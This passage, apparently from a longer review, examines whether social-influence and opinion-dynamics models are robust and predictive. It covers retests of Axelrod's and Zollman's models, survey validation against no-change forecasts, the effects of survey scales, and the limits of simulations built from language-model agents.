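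In the first schedule, every agent acted once before any acted again. In the second, the program drew pairs at random. The third made agents with extreme opinions act more often, and the fourth made moderates act more often. The team ran each schedule 25 times at nine combinations of the confidence limit and an intolerance threshold that determines when agents reject each other.

The first two schedules produced almost the same number of extremists, meaning agents who ended within 0.1 of either end of the scale on at least one issue. Surprisingly, making extremists more active produced the fewest extremists at five of the nine settings, and making moderates more active produced the most at six. The team suggests that active extremists have more encounters that draw them toward other agents' opinions, and concludes that talking to radicals could reduce their numbers.

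The paper describes the result for active moderates as holding at all nine settings, but its table shows it holding at only six. At one of the other three, the order is completely reversed, with active moderates producing the fewest extremists and active extremists the most.

The published analysis of variance also makes it possible to compare the schedule with the two parameters. These are shares of the total variance, calculated from the team's figures:

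| Source of variance | Number of extremists | Number of opinion groups |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence limit | 36% | 65% |
| Intolerance threshold | 34% | Under 1% |
| Interaction of these two | 2% | 2% |
| Schedule on its own | 4% | 2% |
| Schedule interacting with the parameters | 8% | 6% |
| Differences between repeated runs | 16% | 25% |

The schedule's effects were statistically significant but fairly small, and mostly came from interactions. No schedule was consistently best at producing consensus. The evidence therefore supports treating the first two schedules as interchangeable when counting extremists in this model. The other two are different because they depend on an assumption about which people take part in the most conversations. A modeller needs evidence for that assumption, just as for an updating rule.

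The number of people who receive each message can also affect how much disagreement remains. Keijzer and Mäs ran Axelrod's model with 100 agents and compared agents who send each message to one neighbour with agents who send it to all eight, as on social media. Sending to all eight left more disagreement. A sender who changes several neighbours at once makes them more like one another and less like anyone the message did not reach.

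They also varied how much agents favoured similar neighbours, as a stand-in for personalisation. In Axelrod's original rule, an agent that shares one attribute in five with a neighbour has a 20 per cent chance of adopting a new trait from it. Their formula can lower this chance, for example to about 3 per cent, while making very similar agents more likely to copy each other. Stronger personalisation widened the gap between the two ways of communicating, until disagreement was so high that it could hardly rise further.

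However, this experiment had no random changes, and each run ended when the population froze. Klemm and colleagues had shown that such frozen states are unstable, so the difference might not last if agents occasionally changed at random.

### Scientists who share fewer results

The philosopher Kevin Zollman argued in 2007 that a community of scientists is sometimes more reliable when its members know less about each other's results. His model can represent doctors choosing between an old drug that works half the time and a new one that is slightly better or slightly worse. Each doctor prescribes whichever drug currently seems better, and learns from the outcomes of their own patients and those of other doctors in their network. If the new drug is better but everyone gives up on it, nobody collects more evidence about it and the community never discovers its mistake.

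In a fully connected network, every doctor sees the same unlucky results, and all of them may give up on the new drug at once. In a ring, where each doctor communicates with only two others, unlucky results spread more slowly, so somebody is more likely to keep testing the drug until its advantage becomes clear. Zollman found that doctors in sparse networks took longer to agree but were more likely to agree on the better option.

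*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) notes that the new drug's success rate in Zollman's simulations was always 0.501, against 0.5 for the old one. It compares rings with fully connected networks while varying the new drug's rate from 0.501 to 0.7, the number of trials per round from 1 to 6,000, and the number of agents from 4 to 100, with at least 10,000 simulations at each setting tested.

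The benefit of sparse networks appeared only when there were few researchers, they collected little data at a time, and the two options were almost equally good. Otherwise the fully connected network was just as reliable and much faster. Rosenstock and colleagues found that the benefit similarly disappeared in a later model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman. The blogger jweisber reproduced some of their results in a separate Python program.

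The size of the difference matters because a larger difference produces fewer misleading results. Suppose each doctor treats 1,000 patients per round with a new drug that works 50.1 per cent of the time. About 46 per cent of these batches will contain fewer than 500 successes, making the better drug look worse. If the drug works 55 per cent of the time, fewer than one batch in 1,000 will be misleading, so a sparse network has very few misleading results to keep from spreading.

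Other researchers tested Zollman's finding about communication among scientists by changing the structure of the model. *Epistemic Effects of Scientific Interaction* (Borg, Frey, Seselja and colleagues, 2018) presents the argument-based model mentioned in the discussion of fragile results, which failed to reproduce the finding. Houkes and colleagues report that the finding does hold in several models where scientists search a landscape of possible solutions for the highest point. Agreement between different modelling techniques is unusual and counts in the finding's favour, but the argument-based model's failure shows that the finding does not extend to every way of representing research.

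In *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction*, Daniel Frey and Dunja Šešelja kept the basis of Zollman's model but changed how it represents successful theories, interaction between scientists, and scientists' choice of what to work on. They concluded that the effect of connectedness is "highly context-dependent".

Zollman limited the claim to "some contexts" in his abstract, but later writers sometimes dropped the qualification. Rosenstock and colleagues quote one who reported in 2013 that full communication in a research community is suboptimal, without mentioning how hard the problem is. They made a strong claim in the opposite direction in a 2016 preprint of their paper, calling reducing connections "a robustly poor recommendation". The results support this as general advice, since a community that cuts its links usually loses time and gains nothing.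 But a small group working on a very difficult question might still benefit if its members learn roughly as the model assumes.

### Which assumptions made the difference?

Some of the assumptions that mattered most were that certain events could never happen. In Axelrod's model, agents never change spontaneously, and completely different agents never influence each other. Raising a probability from zero to 0.001 can have a much larger effect than raising it from 0.001 to 0.002, because a previously impossible event will eventually happen if the run is long enough. Ordinary sensitivity analysis easily misses these assumptions, because a program without random changes has no input for their rate.

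A larger population restored diversity in Axelrod's noisy model and removed the advantage of sparse networks in Zollman's. Modellers often choose the number of agents to suit their computers, and Rosenstock and colleagues mention that larger networks took longer to run. A result from a few dozen agents may therefore need testing with more agents before anyone applies it to a whole society or profession.

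The direction of influence determined the result for filter bubbles. Changing only the amount of personalisation within one model would have given a consistent answer that another model contradicts. The order of updates had less effect on the broad pattern, at least when it did not favour one type of person. It can still determine what happens to a particular group, as in the earlier example of three agents.

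These five cases can't show how often results about human opinion fail when assumptions change, because they are well known partly for their surprising new results. A test that confirmed an old result would probably have attracted less attention. The cases do show that a result can stand for years before anyone finds the assumption it depends on. Hegselmann's correction came 21 years after the original paper, although Jan Lorenz had described the chaotic transitions in 2006.

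## Do social influence models predict real changes of opinion?

The retests in the last section compared models with other models, so a result that passes them may still be wrong about people. Reviewers of the field have complained for almost twenty years that few modellers check this. In *Statistical physics of social dynamics*, Castellano, Fortunato and Loreto (2007) described a "striking unbalance" between evidence and theory. They wrote that modellers had justified many models mainly by "vague plausibility arguments", whereas recent research on complex networks had started from large new datasets.

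They also gave a common defence of simple models. In physics, the large-scale behaviour of a system often does not depend on the details of its parts, which is called universality. If the same is true of societies, a model that describes individuals crudely could still produce the right overall pattern. This defence only works if results are robust. The retests of Axelrod's model and of filter bubbles are evidence against this, because changing how individuals behave altered the overall pattern in both.

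A 2009 review by Sobkowicz reached a similar conclusion about the evidence, and Flache and colleagues wrote in 2017 that little had changed. They knew of no research that measured how far apart two people's opinions must be before they ignore or repel each other, although many models depend on this distance. Some laboratory experiments partly supported bounded confidence, while another found only assimilative influence. Peralta, Kertész and Iñiguez (2022), in *Opinion dynamics in social networks*, still counted bounded confidence among the few mechanisms with any experimental support. They attributed this to sparse data, which had led modellers to rely on common sense.

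Starnini and colleagues are more optimistic in their recent review. They write that large behavioural datasets, even indirect or biased ones, have allowed researchers to validate models better, and they devote a section to empirical work. But they list connecting models more closely to data among the field's emerging frontiers.

### Can a model beat a forecast of no change?

Calibration means choosing a model's parameter values to fit data, and validation means testing the calibrated model on other data. Moor-Smith and Carpentras (2026), in *Testing the validity of multiple opinion dynamics models*, applied both to four models. Two were the bounded-confidence models of Deffuant and colleagues and of Hegselmann and Krause. The third takes its updating rule from experimental data. The fourth, by Duggins, combines several psychological effects, including intolerance and conformity.

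Each model takes the distribution of opinions in one survey wave and predicts the distribution in the next. The error is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that people would have to move along the scale to turn the predicted distribution into the real one. For example, if a model places 10 per cent of people at 0.4 when they are really at 0.6, and gets everyone else right, the error is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. E is the sum of the errors over all the predicted waves.

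A total error of 4.8 is better than one of 5.0, but neither is any use if random guessing would give 2.3. Moor-Smith and Carpentras therefore compared each model with a null model, which predicts that the next wave will be identical to the last. Their score is

V = 1 − E(model)/E(null model)

This measure, V, is called explained variance, although it compares distances, not variances. A perfect model scores 1, a model as accurate as the null model scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. If opinions move by a total of 0.30 over the waves and a model's errors add up to 0.24, V is 1 − 0.24/0.30 = 0.2. Every prediction starts from the opinions measured in the previous wave, so a model's earlier errors don't carry over into later predictions.

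They first checked that the method could succeed. For each model they generated 100 artificial datasets, each with 1,000 agents and ten waves, and used the first five waves for calibration. When opinions changed enough between waves, calibration found parameter values that predicted about as well as the true ones. For three of the models, it still worked after they added a little random noise to the data.

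Duggins's model was the exception. Even with the true parameter values, 72 per cent of its runs did worse than the null model. Each run draws new personal traits for every agent, so two runs with the same settings can develop very differently. Under the settings Duggins recommended, agents' opinions also changed little. In such conditions, the null model can beat the model that generated the data. For example, if only one pair of agents meets between two waves, the null model is wrong only about that pair. The true model picks a pair at random, probably the wrong one, and is then wrong about both pairs.

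The test on real data used the European Social Survey, which has repeated the same questions in many countries every two years since 2002. Most answers barely changed. The test used six of the series in which the movements between waves added up to at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1: trust in other people in Hungary, happiness and religious belief in Portugal, attitudes to immigration in the United Kingdom, trust in the United Nations in Slovenia, and satisfaction with democracy in Finland.

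All four models scored about zero, and none consistently beat the null model. Calibration tended to "freeze" them by choosing parameter values at which opinions hardly change. In the simulated tests, it did this by cutting the number of meetings almost to zero, shrinking the confidence limit until no agent influenced another, or, in Duggins's model, reducing the distance over which agents have contacts.

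### What a score of zero tells us

Moor-Smith and Carpentras conclude that real changes of opinion do not seem to follow any of the four models. They note that they tested only four models, and that each wave of the survey had different respondents, so they had to assume that large samples still represent the same population. They also note that their score penalises highly random models. For example, a good model of a fair die gives every number the same probability, but a method that compares single runs with single outcomes would penalise it.

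The last of these limits matters most for Duggins's model. It failed the test on data it generated itself, so its failure on survey data is weak evidence about whether it is right. The two bounded-confidence models easily passed the test on their own generated data, so their results on survey data are informative.

Surveying different people in each wave is a smaller problem. Suppose 1,500 people answer in each wave, and their answers form a bell curve with a standard deviation of a quarter of the scale. Two samples from an unchanged population would differ by about 0.012 on average. A series that only just passes the threshold of 0.3 moves by about 0.03 between waves, since eleven waves have ten gaps. Sampling noise would therefore limit even a perfect model to a score of about 0.6, which is still far above zero.

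The freezing, at least in Deffuant's model, more likely happens because the model's rule makes some changes impossible. When two agents meet, they move equal distances towards each other, so the population's average opinion never changes. Suppose that everyone in a country becomes more favourable to immigration by 0.03. The null model's error is then 0.03. Deffuant's model keeps the old average in all its predictions, so its error is at least 0.03 whatever its parameter values. Calibration can at best match the null model's error, and freezing the agents is a simple way to do that. Hegselmann and Krause's model can shift the average, but only as a side effect of agents averaging within their groups.

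How much this explains the scores depends on how much of the change in the six series was a shift in the average. But it suggests that the models may lack a cause of change as well as the right rule of influence. Satisfaction with democracy can fall after a scandal without anyone persuading anyone else. A population's opinions also change as older people die and younger ones reach adulthood, which *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement* studies across countries. A model in which a fixed set of agents responds only to one another leaves out both outside events and this turnover in the population.

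### Better scores on known data

Other researchers have reported much closer matches between models and surveys. In *A Psychologically-Motivated Model of Opinion Change with Applications to American Politics*, Duggins (2017) compared two sets of American data with the model that Moor-Smith and Carpentras later tested. Its agents hold conversations, shift what they say towards what others have said, and move away from opinions too far from their own. Duggins searched for parameter values that reproduced survey answers on issues such as gun control and healthcare. The matches were close for several issues but weaker for abortion and immigration. With another search, the model reproduced the way Americans' political views spread out between 1994 and 2014.

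In both cases Duggins chose parameter values to match the data that the model then reproduced. The fit shows that the model can produce such distributions, which many simpler models cannot, but not that it would have predicted them. Duggins calls the result an "existence proof", not evidence of a simulation that can forecast precisely.

Devia and Giordano (2023), in *Classification-Based Opinion Formation Model Embedding Agents’ Psychological Traits*, came closer to a forecast. Their agents perceive only roughly how much others agree with a statement, and each has its own mixture of conformism, radicalism and stubbornness. They started the model from answers to the 2005 to 2009 World Values Survey and compared its results with the next wave, from 2010 to 2014. They made 780 comparisons, covering 30 questions in each of 26 countries. They counted a prediction as accurate if its average error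 was below about a third of a step on the survey's ten-point scale.

The model was accurate in 97 per cent of cases, compared with 43 per cent for a null model. But Devia and Giordano had chosen the agents' traits separately for each question, using the answers from the later wave that the model was supposed to predict. They then ran a stricter test in which the agents in each country kept the same traits for every question. They chose the traits using 25 of the questions, tested the model on the other five, and repeated this until they had tested it on all 30.

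Accuracy fell to 28 per cent. The published errors also make it possible to calculate Moor-Smith and Carpentras's score for both tests:

| Forecast | Average error per question | V |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 10.56 | 0 |
| Traits chosen separately for each question | 3.28 | 0.69 |
| Traits chosen using other questions | 11.67 | −0.11 |

On questions that were not used to choose the traits, the model's predictions were slightly worse than assuming that nothing would change. Devia and Giordano point out that people may be more stubborn about some subjects than others, which would make the stricter test unfair. But if the traits must be chosen anew for each question using its answers, the model cannot forecast those answers.

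On the stricter test, the model did beat the null model in five of the 26 countries, including four of the five where opinions had changed most. These successes are weaker evidence for the model than they seem, because a model that moves opinions everywhere will tend to do best where they happened to move a lot.

In an earlier paper, *A framework to analyze opinion formation models*, Devia and Giordano (2022) tested only whether models produce the right kind of change. They sorted 675 distributions from each of three World Values Survey waves into five categories, from perfect consensus to an almost even spread. About 45 per cent changed category between one wave and the next, and almost any category could turn into any other. The standard models they tested were biased towards consensus. On a scale from −1 to 1, the bounded confidence model with a limit of 0.7 always ended in perfect consensus.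 With a limit of 0.1, it never moved a distribution to another category, so it was right only for the roughly 55 per cent that stayed in the same category in the surveys.

Banisch and Shamon (2022), in *Validating argument-based opinion dynamics with survey experiments*, used a survey experiment on six ways of generating electricity. In their model, an opinion depends on the arguments a person has accepted, and people more readily accept arguments that fit the opinion they already hold. They estimated the strength of this bias from how participants changed their opinions after reading arguments. Then they simulated a whole population and looked for the bias strength that best reproduced the distribution of opinions in the same survey.

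The parameter value that matched the survey distribution was compatible with the value estimated from the experiment. This is better evidence than a good fit alone, because fitting a parameter to a distribution doesn't show whether its value is realistic. However, the match also required a second adjustment, a stream of random arguments from outside the population, which had about as much effect as social influence. The distribution also came from a single survey, so the match doesn't test whether the model can predict later changes of opinion.

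| Study | What the modellers used for fitting | What the model predicted beyond that |
|---|---|---|
| Duggins | The distributions to be reproduced | Nothing |
| Devia and Giordano, first test | Later answers to the same question | Nothing |
| Devia and Giordano, stricter test | Later answers to other questions | Answers to new questions, slightly worse than no change |
| Banisch and Shamon | Individual changes, then the distribution of opinions | Nothing later, but the two estimates of bias were compatible |
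| Moor-Smith and Carpentras | Earlier survey waves | Later waves, about as well as no change |

The favourable and unfavourable results are therefore consistent. These models can reproduce many distributions that the modeller already knows, but in the two studies that tested models on data left out of the fitting, they did no better overall than a forecast of no change.

### Different rules can leave the same traces

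Survey waves show how many people hold each opinion, but not who changed their mind. If half of a population supports a policy in both waves, anywhere from nobody to everybody may have changed sides. A calibrated model that freezes its agents' opinions matches the totals in either case. The freezing in Moor-Smith and Carpentras's test is therefore not evidence that individuals are stubborn.

The shape of an opinion distribution does not identify the influence rule either. Flache and colleagues looked at where people in France placed themselves between left and right in the 2012 European Social Survey. The answers had a strong peak in the centre, which assimilative influence would explain; smaller groups on both sides, which bounded confidence would explain; and peaks at the two ends, which a mixture of attraction and repulsion would explain. But the peaks at the ends might also arise because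 some people like to choose extreme answers.

Devia and Giordano also found that very different mixtures of traits in their fitted model could match the survey about equally well. Most of these mixtures included a lot of stubbornness, but they warn that an agent whose opinion stays the same might be refusing to listen, avoiding people who disagree, or never meeting any. The equations cannot distinguish between these explanations, but anyone designing a policy to reduce polarization would need to know which one is right.

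Experiments can distinguish between influence rules that surveys cannot tell apart. Flache and colleagues propose varying the order in which people meet. If influence is assimilative, the order should hardly matter. If people repel each other when they disagree strongly, a group should polarize more when its members meet opponents first and like-minded people later. Meeting like-minded people first reduces the differences, so fewer later meetings cause repulsion. An experimenter could test this prediction without measuring the exact difference of opinion at which repulsion begins.

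### Survey scales can stretch opinions unevenly

Someone who "strongly agrees" with a statement is more favourable than someone who "somewhat agrees", but nobody knows by how much. Surveys usually code such answers as 5 and 4, and modellers treat the difference between those numbers as a distance between opinions. Two equally good scales must put people in the same order, but they can space them differently. In one simulation in *The psychometric house-of-mirrors* (Carpentras and Quayle, 2023), the opinions of the same 100,000 people looked evenly spread on one scale, had one peak on a second, and had two peaks on a third.

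The spacing between opinions on a scale matters because updating rules depend on distance. Suppose three people hold opinions of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, with a confidence limit of 0.35. Neighbouring opinions are 0.3 apart, so under Hegselmann and Krause's rule all three people end at 0.5. If another questionnaire recorded the square of each number, the opinions would be 0.04, 0.25 and 0.64. Their order would be the same, but the third person would be 0.39 from the second and would never move, so the same rule would produce a split instead of consensus.

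Carpentras and Quayle found such distortions in real data from a survey of more than 140,000 people, which included five questions about trust in science. They made one scale from the first three questions and another from the last three. A score of 10 on the first corresponded to about 7 on the second. For each country, they then ran Deffuant's model twice, starting with opinions measured on each scale. The two predictions of average opinion differed by up to 26 per cent of the scale, and for some countries one predicted that people would be positive about science and the other negative.

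A distorted scale can also make a correct model look wrong. Carpentras and Quayle used Deffuant's model to generate opinions at two points in time, then applied the same distortion to both, as a questionnaire might. When they ran the model from the distorted starting opinions, with the correct parameter values, the result looked very different from the distorted final opinions, so a researcher who had only the distorted data would have rejected the model.

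This weakens every negative result based on survey scales, including Moor-Smith and Carpentras's, but it can't explain every failure of the models. If people at all points of a distribution become more favourable, the average rises on any scale that preserves the order of opinions. Deffuant's model keeps the average constant on whichever scale it uses, so changing the scale would not let it reproduce such a shift.

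One remedy Carpentras and Quayle suggest is to calibrate the spacing between answers. On an eleven-point scale with fixed ends, this adds nine parameters. The model would then fit known data more easily, so testing it on new data would matter even more. They also suggest that researchers could agree on one standard scale for each subject, but expect this to be extremely difficult.

### Few surveys follow the same people

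Panel data, collected by interviewing the same people repeatedly, would show who changed their mind and in which direction. The European Social Survey and the World Values Survey draw a new sample each time, so they cannot show this. Panels are expensive and shrink quickly. *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026) describes an American panel that began with 1,999 people in September 2026 and had 1,036 left eight weeks later. If people who drop out differ from those who stay, the remaining group no longer represents the population.

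Even a complete panel would not show who influenced whom. Researchers would also need to know whom each person talks to and what those people think, and survey respondents cannot report their friends' opinions reliably. Flache and colleagues see more promise in studies that follow everyone in a school class or workplace, recording both friendships and opinions. Statistical methods for such data can distinguish friends becoming more similar from similar people becoming friends, which look alike in a single survey. By 2017 many of these studies had documented social influence, but they had not established whether it was assimilative, limited by distance or repulsive. These studies also cover small groups, whereas the models often describe whole societies.

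### What can a model explain without forecasting?

Many modellers would say they never meant to forecast. Moor-Smith and Carpentras acknowledge that researchers in social simulation disagree about whether their models should explain or predict. Modellers can answer Abelson's 1964 question with a model that produces two opposed camps, whether or not any real society works that way.

This reply works for claims about what is possible. Lorenz and colleagues, for example, used a general equation to show that polarization can arise without repulsion. No survey could overturn that result, or Qiu and colleagues' lock-in theorem as a claim about what can happen. The reply also works when models are used to find gaps in an argument, as models with repulsive influence did for the claim that personalised feeds must polarize people.

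The reply does not apply to claims that a mechanism caused a particular change, that its effect will be large or soon, or that a policy based on it would work. Banisch and Shamon point out that the field already has many possible explanations of polarization, and that some lead to opposite recommendations about filter bubbles. Choosing between them requires evidence about people. Flache and colleagues therefore recommend that modellers state in advance whether they are exploring a theory or trying to match data from a particular setting, so that readers know how to judge the result.

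A failed forecast does not prove that a mechanism is absent. Friends may well influence one another, but by less than the news or the economy does. A model containing only the friends' influence would then score about zero and be a poor guide to what will happen next.

A robust model can still fail to predict changes of opinion. In both of the bounded-confidence models that Moor-Smith and Carpentras tested, more tolerance generally leads to fewer opinion groups, yet neither model could predict the next survey wave better than assuming no change. Devia and Giordano halved or doubled each of their model's three main parameters in turn, and it still matched between 94 and 98 per cent of the survey results. The match was so stable because they chose new traits for the agents every time, and it disappeared on questions that they had not used to choose those traits.

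## Do simulations with language-model agents provide an independent check?

Most of the models so far represent each agent as a number and update it with a formula. Since about 2023, some modellers have instead used large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The modellers give each agent a starting opinion and often a description of a person, and the agents then exchange messages.

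Language-model agents are attractive for robustness analysis because nobody has to write an updating rule for them. An agent reads an argument and writes a reply, and it may be persuaded by the argument, ignore it or become more opposed to it. If such agents reached the same result as an equation model, the result would hold in two models that share few simplifications. This representational test would be especially useful for predictions about AI and human values, because the equation models that represent individuals all assume assimilative influence.

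### A hundred agents and one authority

Qiu and colleagues ran a simulation with language-model agents alongside their equations. They used GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, to simulate 100 agents, each with a written belief on a topic from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. The four topics included whether population decline is good for future generations and whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not stepping down.

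In each round, an "authority", also played by GPT-4.1 Nano, read all the agents' statements and combined them into one. The agents consulted the authority as an expert and rewrote their beliefs, following an instruction about how much to trust it, such as "high trust". A larger model, GPT-4.1, scored every belief on a scale from 0 to 1, whose ends represented opposite stances.

Diversity fell on all four topics, and each group converged near 0.1 or 0.9. Beliefs about Ginsburg started in two clusters with an average close to 0.5 and had converged around 0.9 after 200 rounds. Qiu and colleagues report that the pattern held across eight runs and with different starting beliefs.

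The convergence gives little support to Qiu and colleagues' lock-in theorem, because plain averaging also predicts convergence when everyone listens to the same authority, whether or not agents count evidence twice. The agents received no new evidence, so the simulation cannot show that their final beliefs would resist new evidence. Qiu and colleagues say they would like to study this.

If the authority had reported the average belief about Ginsburg, the groups would have stayed near 0.5 instead of ending near the extremes. The authority may have favoured whichever view was more common, or GPT-4.1 Nano may be biased on the subject. Experiments with other language models make the second explanation plausible.

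### Opinions that come from the language model

Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, connected 20 agents played by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and let them discuss subjects such as Bitcoin, veganism and euthanasia for 80 rounds. The agents usually came close to consensus. DeGroot's averaging model predicts that a group will end up at the average of its starting opinions, weighted by each agent's influence in the network. When the researchers sorted the final opinions into for, neutral and against, this prediction was right 32 per cent of the time, about as often as a random guess.

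The subject affected the groups' final opinions more than their starting opinions did. In 150 further runs that began with a large majority on one side, groups that started in favour of Bitcoin could still turn against it, while groups discussing veganism tended to become favourable.

A small addition to the averaging rule can produce this behaviour. Let b be the language model's own opinion on a subject and s the strength of its pull:

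xᵢ(t+1) = (1 − s)[aᵢ₁x₁(t) + … + aᵢₙxₙ(t)] + sb

The largest distance between any agent and b shrinks by at least the fraction s in each round, so every agent ends at b wherever the group started. If s is 0.1 and everyone starts 0.5 away from b, they are within about 0.06 of b after 20 rounds and practically at b after 80.

Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, tested a version of this rule that also includes attachment to the first opinion. They fitted it to discussions among agents running Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, and tested it on other discussions. Including the pull towards b reduced the error in the predicted average opinion by up to 88 per cent.

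People have leanings too, but those leanings differ from person to person. A hundred copies of one language model share the same b, so they can drift together in a way that a hundred people would not.

The pull also differs between language models. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) had groups of three agents diagnose diseases from lists of symptoms. An agent's confidence in the right answer often rose above the highest starting confidence among the three. Neither averaging nor the Friedkin-Johnsen rule can produce this, so Pokharel and Dantu added a hidden "anchor" that draws each agent towards an opinion of its own. They fitted the rule to two runs of each case and used it to predict the changes of opinion in a third. A perfect prediction scores 1, and a negative score is worse than always predicting the average change.

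| Language model | Anchor rule, runs used for fitting | Anchor rule, new runs | Plain averaging, new runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.61 | −0.94 | 0.13 |

The anchor clearly helped only for Llama. For gpt-oss-20b, a rule that seemed to fit well was useless on new runs, much like the opinion models that matched surveys only when the modelers had already seen the survey results.

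These results show that language-model agents do not simply reproduce the equations, so they can contradict an equation model, as any useful check must be able to do. But they often depart from the equations because of biases from training that have nothing to do with how people influence one another.

### Prompts that contain the rule

Some simulations agree with the equations because the modeller put the equations' assumptions into the prompt. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fitted the DeGroot and Friedkin-Johnsen rules to groups of five agents discussing an invented person called Noah. Under DeGroot's rule, the leftover error was 0.0087 for DeepSeek V3 and 1.1025 for Mistral Large, about 127 times as large. The researchers conclude that most of the language models they tried are largely consistent with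 the Friedkin-Johnsen rule.

However, in every round after the first, the prompt instructed agents to "combine others' messages with your previous opinions", which nearly describes averaging. For the Friedkin-Johnsen runs, the prompt also included each agent's first opinion. A good fit therefore shows that a language model can follow the instruction. It is weak evidence that agents would average opinions without the instruction, and even weaker evidence that people do.

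The same problem affects the most impressive match in Yazici and colleagues' study. Although DeGroot's model failed to predict where groups ended, it accurately predicted how fast they converged. In theory, disagreement halves every

ln 2 / (−ln|λ₂|)

rounds, where λ₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of weights, a number that is closer to 1 when differences die out slowly. Disagreement should halve about every three rounds if λ₂ is 0.8 and every six or seven if it is 0.9, and the observed times followed this curve closely. But after each round the prompt reminded agents how much weight to give their own opinion, for example 80 per cent. When the team removed these percentages in a separate set of runs, the final disagreement was twice as large (0.165 instead of 0.083).

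In some simulations, researchers still write the updating rule into the code. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) had agents debate whether a ship remains the same ship after all its parts have been replaced. Each agent's opinion was a whole number from 0 to 6. The program moved an agent's opinion one step towards its opponent's if the agent wrote that it accepted an argument, and one step away if it rejected the argument. The language model's output determined whether attraction or repulsion occurred, but the researchers had decided that rejecting an argument means moving away from it. Even with this fixed rule, the two language models they tried produced substantially different patterns.

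Qiu and colleagues instruct the agents in their simulation to trust the authority. They therefore assume that people trust AI enough to create a feedback loop, which is one of the main uncertainties in their theory.

### Bullet points and other small changes

Prompts can also affect results in unintended ways. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, used a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or to gain at the other's expense. They described the players as strategic and out to maximise their payoff, either in a paragraph or in a bulleted list with the same meaning. With OpenAI's gpt-5.2, players cooperated 76 percentage points less often when the description was a list than when it was a paragraph.

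The gap was about 77 points for claude-haiku-4-5, 36 for gemini-2.5-flash and 1 for deepseek-v3.2. A researcher who had tested only the DeepSeek model would have concluded that the format didn't matter. Changing how the prompt presented the history of the game had only small effects on gpt-5.2, so these simulations aren't sensitive to every change, but it would have been hard to predict which changes would matter.

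An experiment with people and AI suggests that wording may affect polarization. In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) arranged 25 positions in a grid and asked whether red meat causes cancer and heart disease. At each position, a participant read the statements from neighbouring positions, chose the one the group would most likely agree with, and reworded it. A new participant took over each position in every round, for eight rounds. One network had 200 people, and another had 100 people and 100 turns by the language model Grok-4-Fast.

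| Network | Runs | Final polarization |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 1 | 0.45 |
| People and Grok | 1 | 0.20 |
| Grok only, asked for the group's likely view | 21 | 0.36 |
| Grok only, asked for its own opinion | 21 | 0.57 |

Polarization here is the variance of the statements, each coded as −1, 0 or 1. Grok's networks were on average less polarized than the human network under one instruction and more polarized under the other. The difference between the two instructions was statistically significant (p = 0.019).

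Gaubert and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and the low figure for the mixed network comes from a single run on a single question. The human participants judged what a group would accept, and each took part only once, so the experiment did not measure whether anyone changed their own mind.

### One language model in many roles

Modellers often give agents different identities to make them differ. Savcisens, Dies and colleagues tested this in *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (2026), using 2,560 runs with networks of 48 agents judging medical statements. Labels such as "mathematician" or "clinical physician" changed how individual agents revised their beliefs but had little effect on how much the group agreed. Mixing in language models with different specialist training changed group agreement a lot. All 15 models came from the Llama 3 family, so even this mixture was less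 varied than it could have been.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites critical reviews that found a related problem, which is that agents drift towards an "average persona" and differ less from one another. A hundred such agents agreeing is a little like the witnesses in Harris's Room B agreeing after they have arranged to give the same answer.

Language models may also change their opinions more easily than people do. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people debated with a chatbot that took the opposite side. Their opinions moved 0.12 points more on the rating scale than those of a control group who only read fixed statements, a difference that was not statistically significant. The chatbot's opinions moved 1.20 points. A simulation that used such chatbots in place of people would exaggerate how quickly arguments change minds, and would tend to predict convergence regardless of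 the mechanism being tested.

Using models from different companies reduces these problems but may not remove them, because the companies train on much of the same public text, including research on social influence. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, warn that an apparently spontaneous echo chamber may be a language model reproducing a pattern from published studies. If so, the simulation agrees with the older models because its language model was trained on research that describes their results.

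### How researchers have validated these simulations

Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies that used language-model agents. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective judgements, such as whether people or another language model found the agents' behaviour believable. About half included some objective comparison with outside evidence, which the reviewers consider progress over older agent-based models. But many comparisons did not test what the simulation was meant to explain. For example, realistic prose is weak evidence that a simulation correctly explains how opinions spread.

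Other studies compared their agents with an earlier model, which helps only if someone has validated that model. *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (2025) calibrated agents on real social media data and compared their opinion changes with the Friedkin-Johnsen rule. The overall results were often similar, but the agents' opinions changed more abruptly. That comparison can't show whether the agents or the rule better match how people change their minds.

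Most of the reviewed studies also drew their conclusions from a single run, partly because of the cost. Larooij and Törnberg estimate that a simple simulation with 100 agents and 100 steps cost about $5 with GPT-4.1 Nano at June 2025 prices, and $100 with the full GPT-4.1. Testing ten values of each of two parameters, with ten runs per combination, takes 1,000 runs, which would cost $5,000 with the cheaper model. With the full model, it would cost $100,000 by their per-run estimate, although they state half a million dollars. A Sobol analysis with eight inputs and 10,000 settings would cost $50,000 with the cheaper model, even with one run per setting.

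### Designing a stronger check

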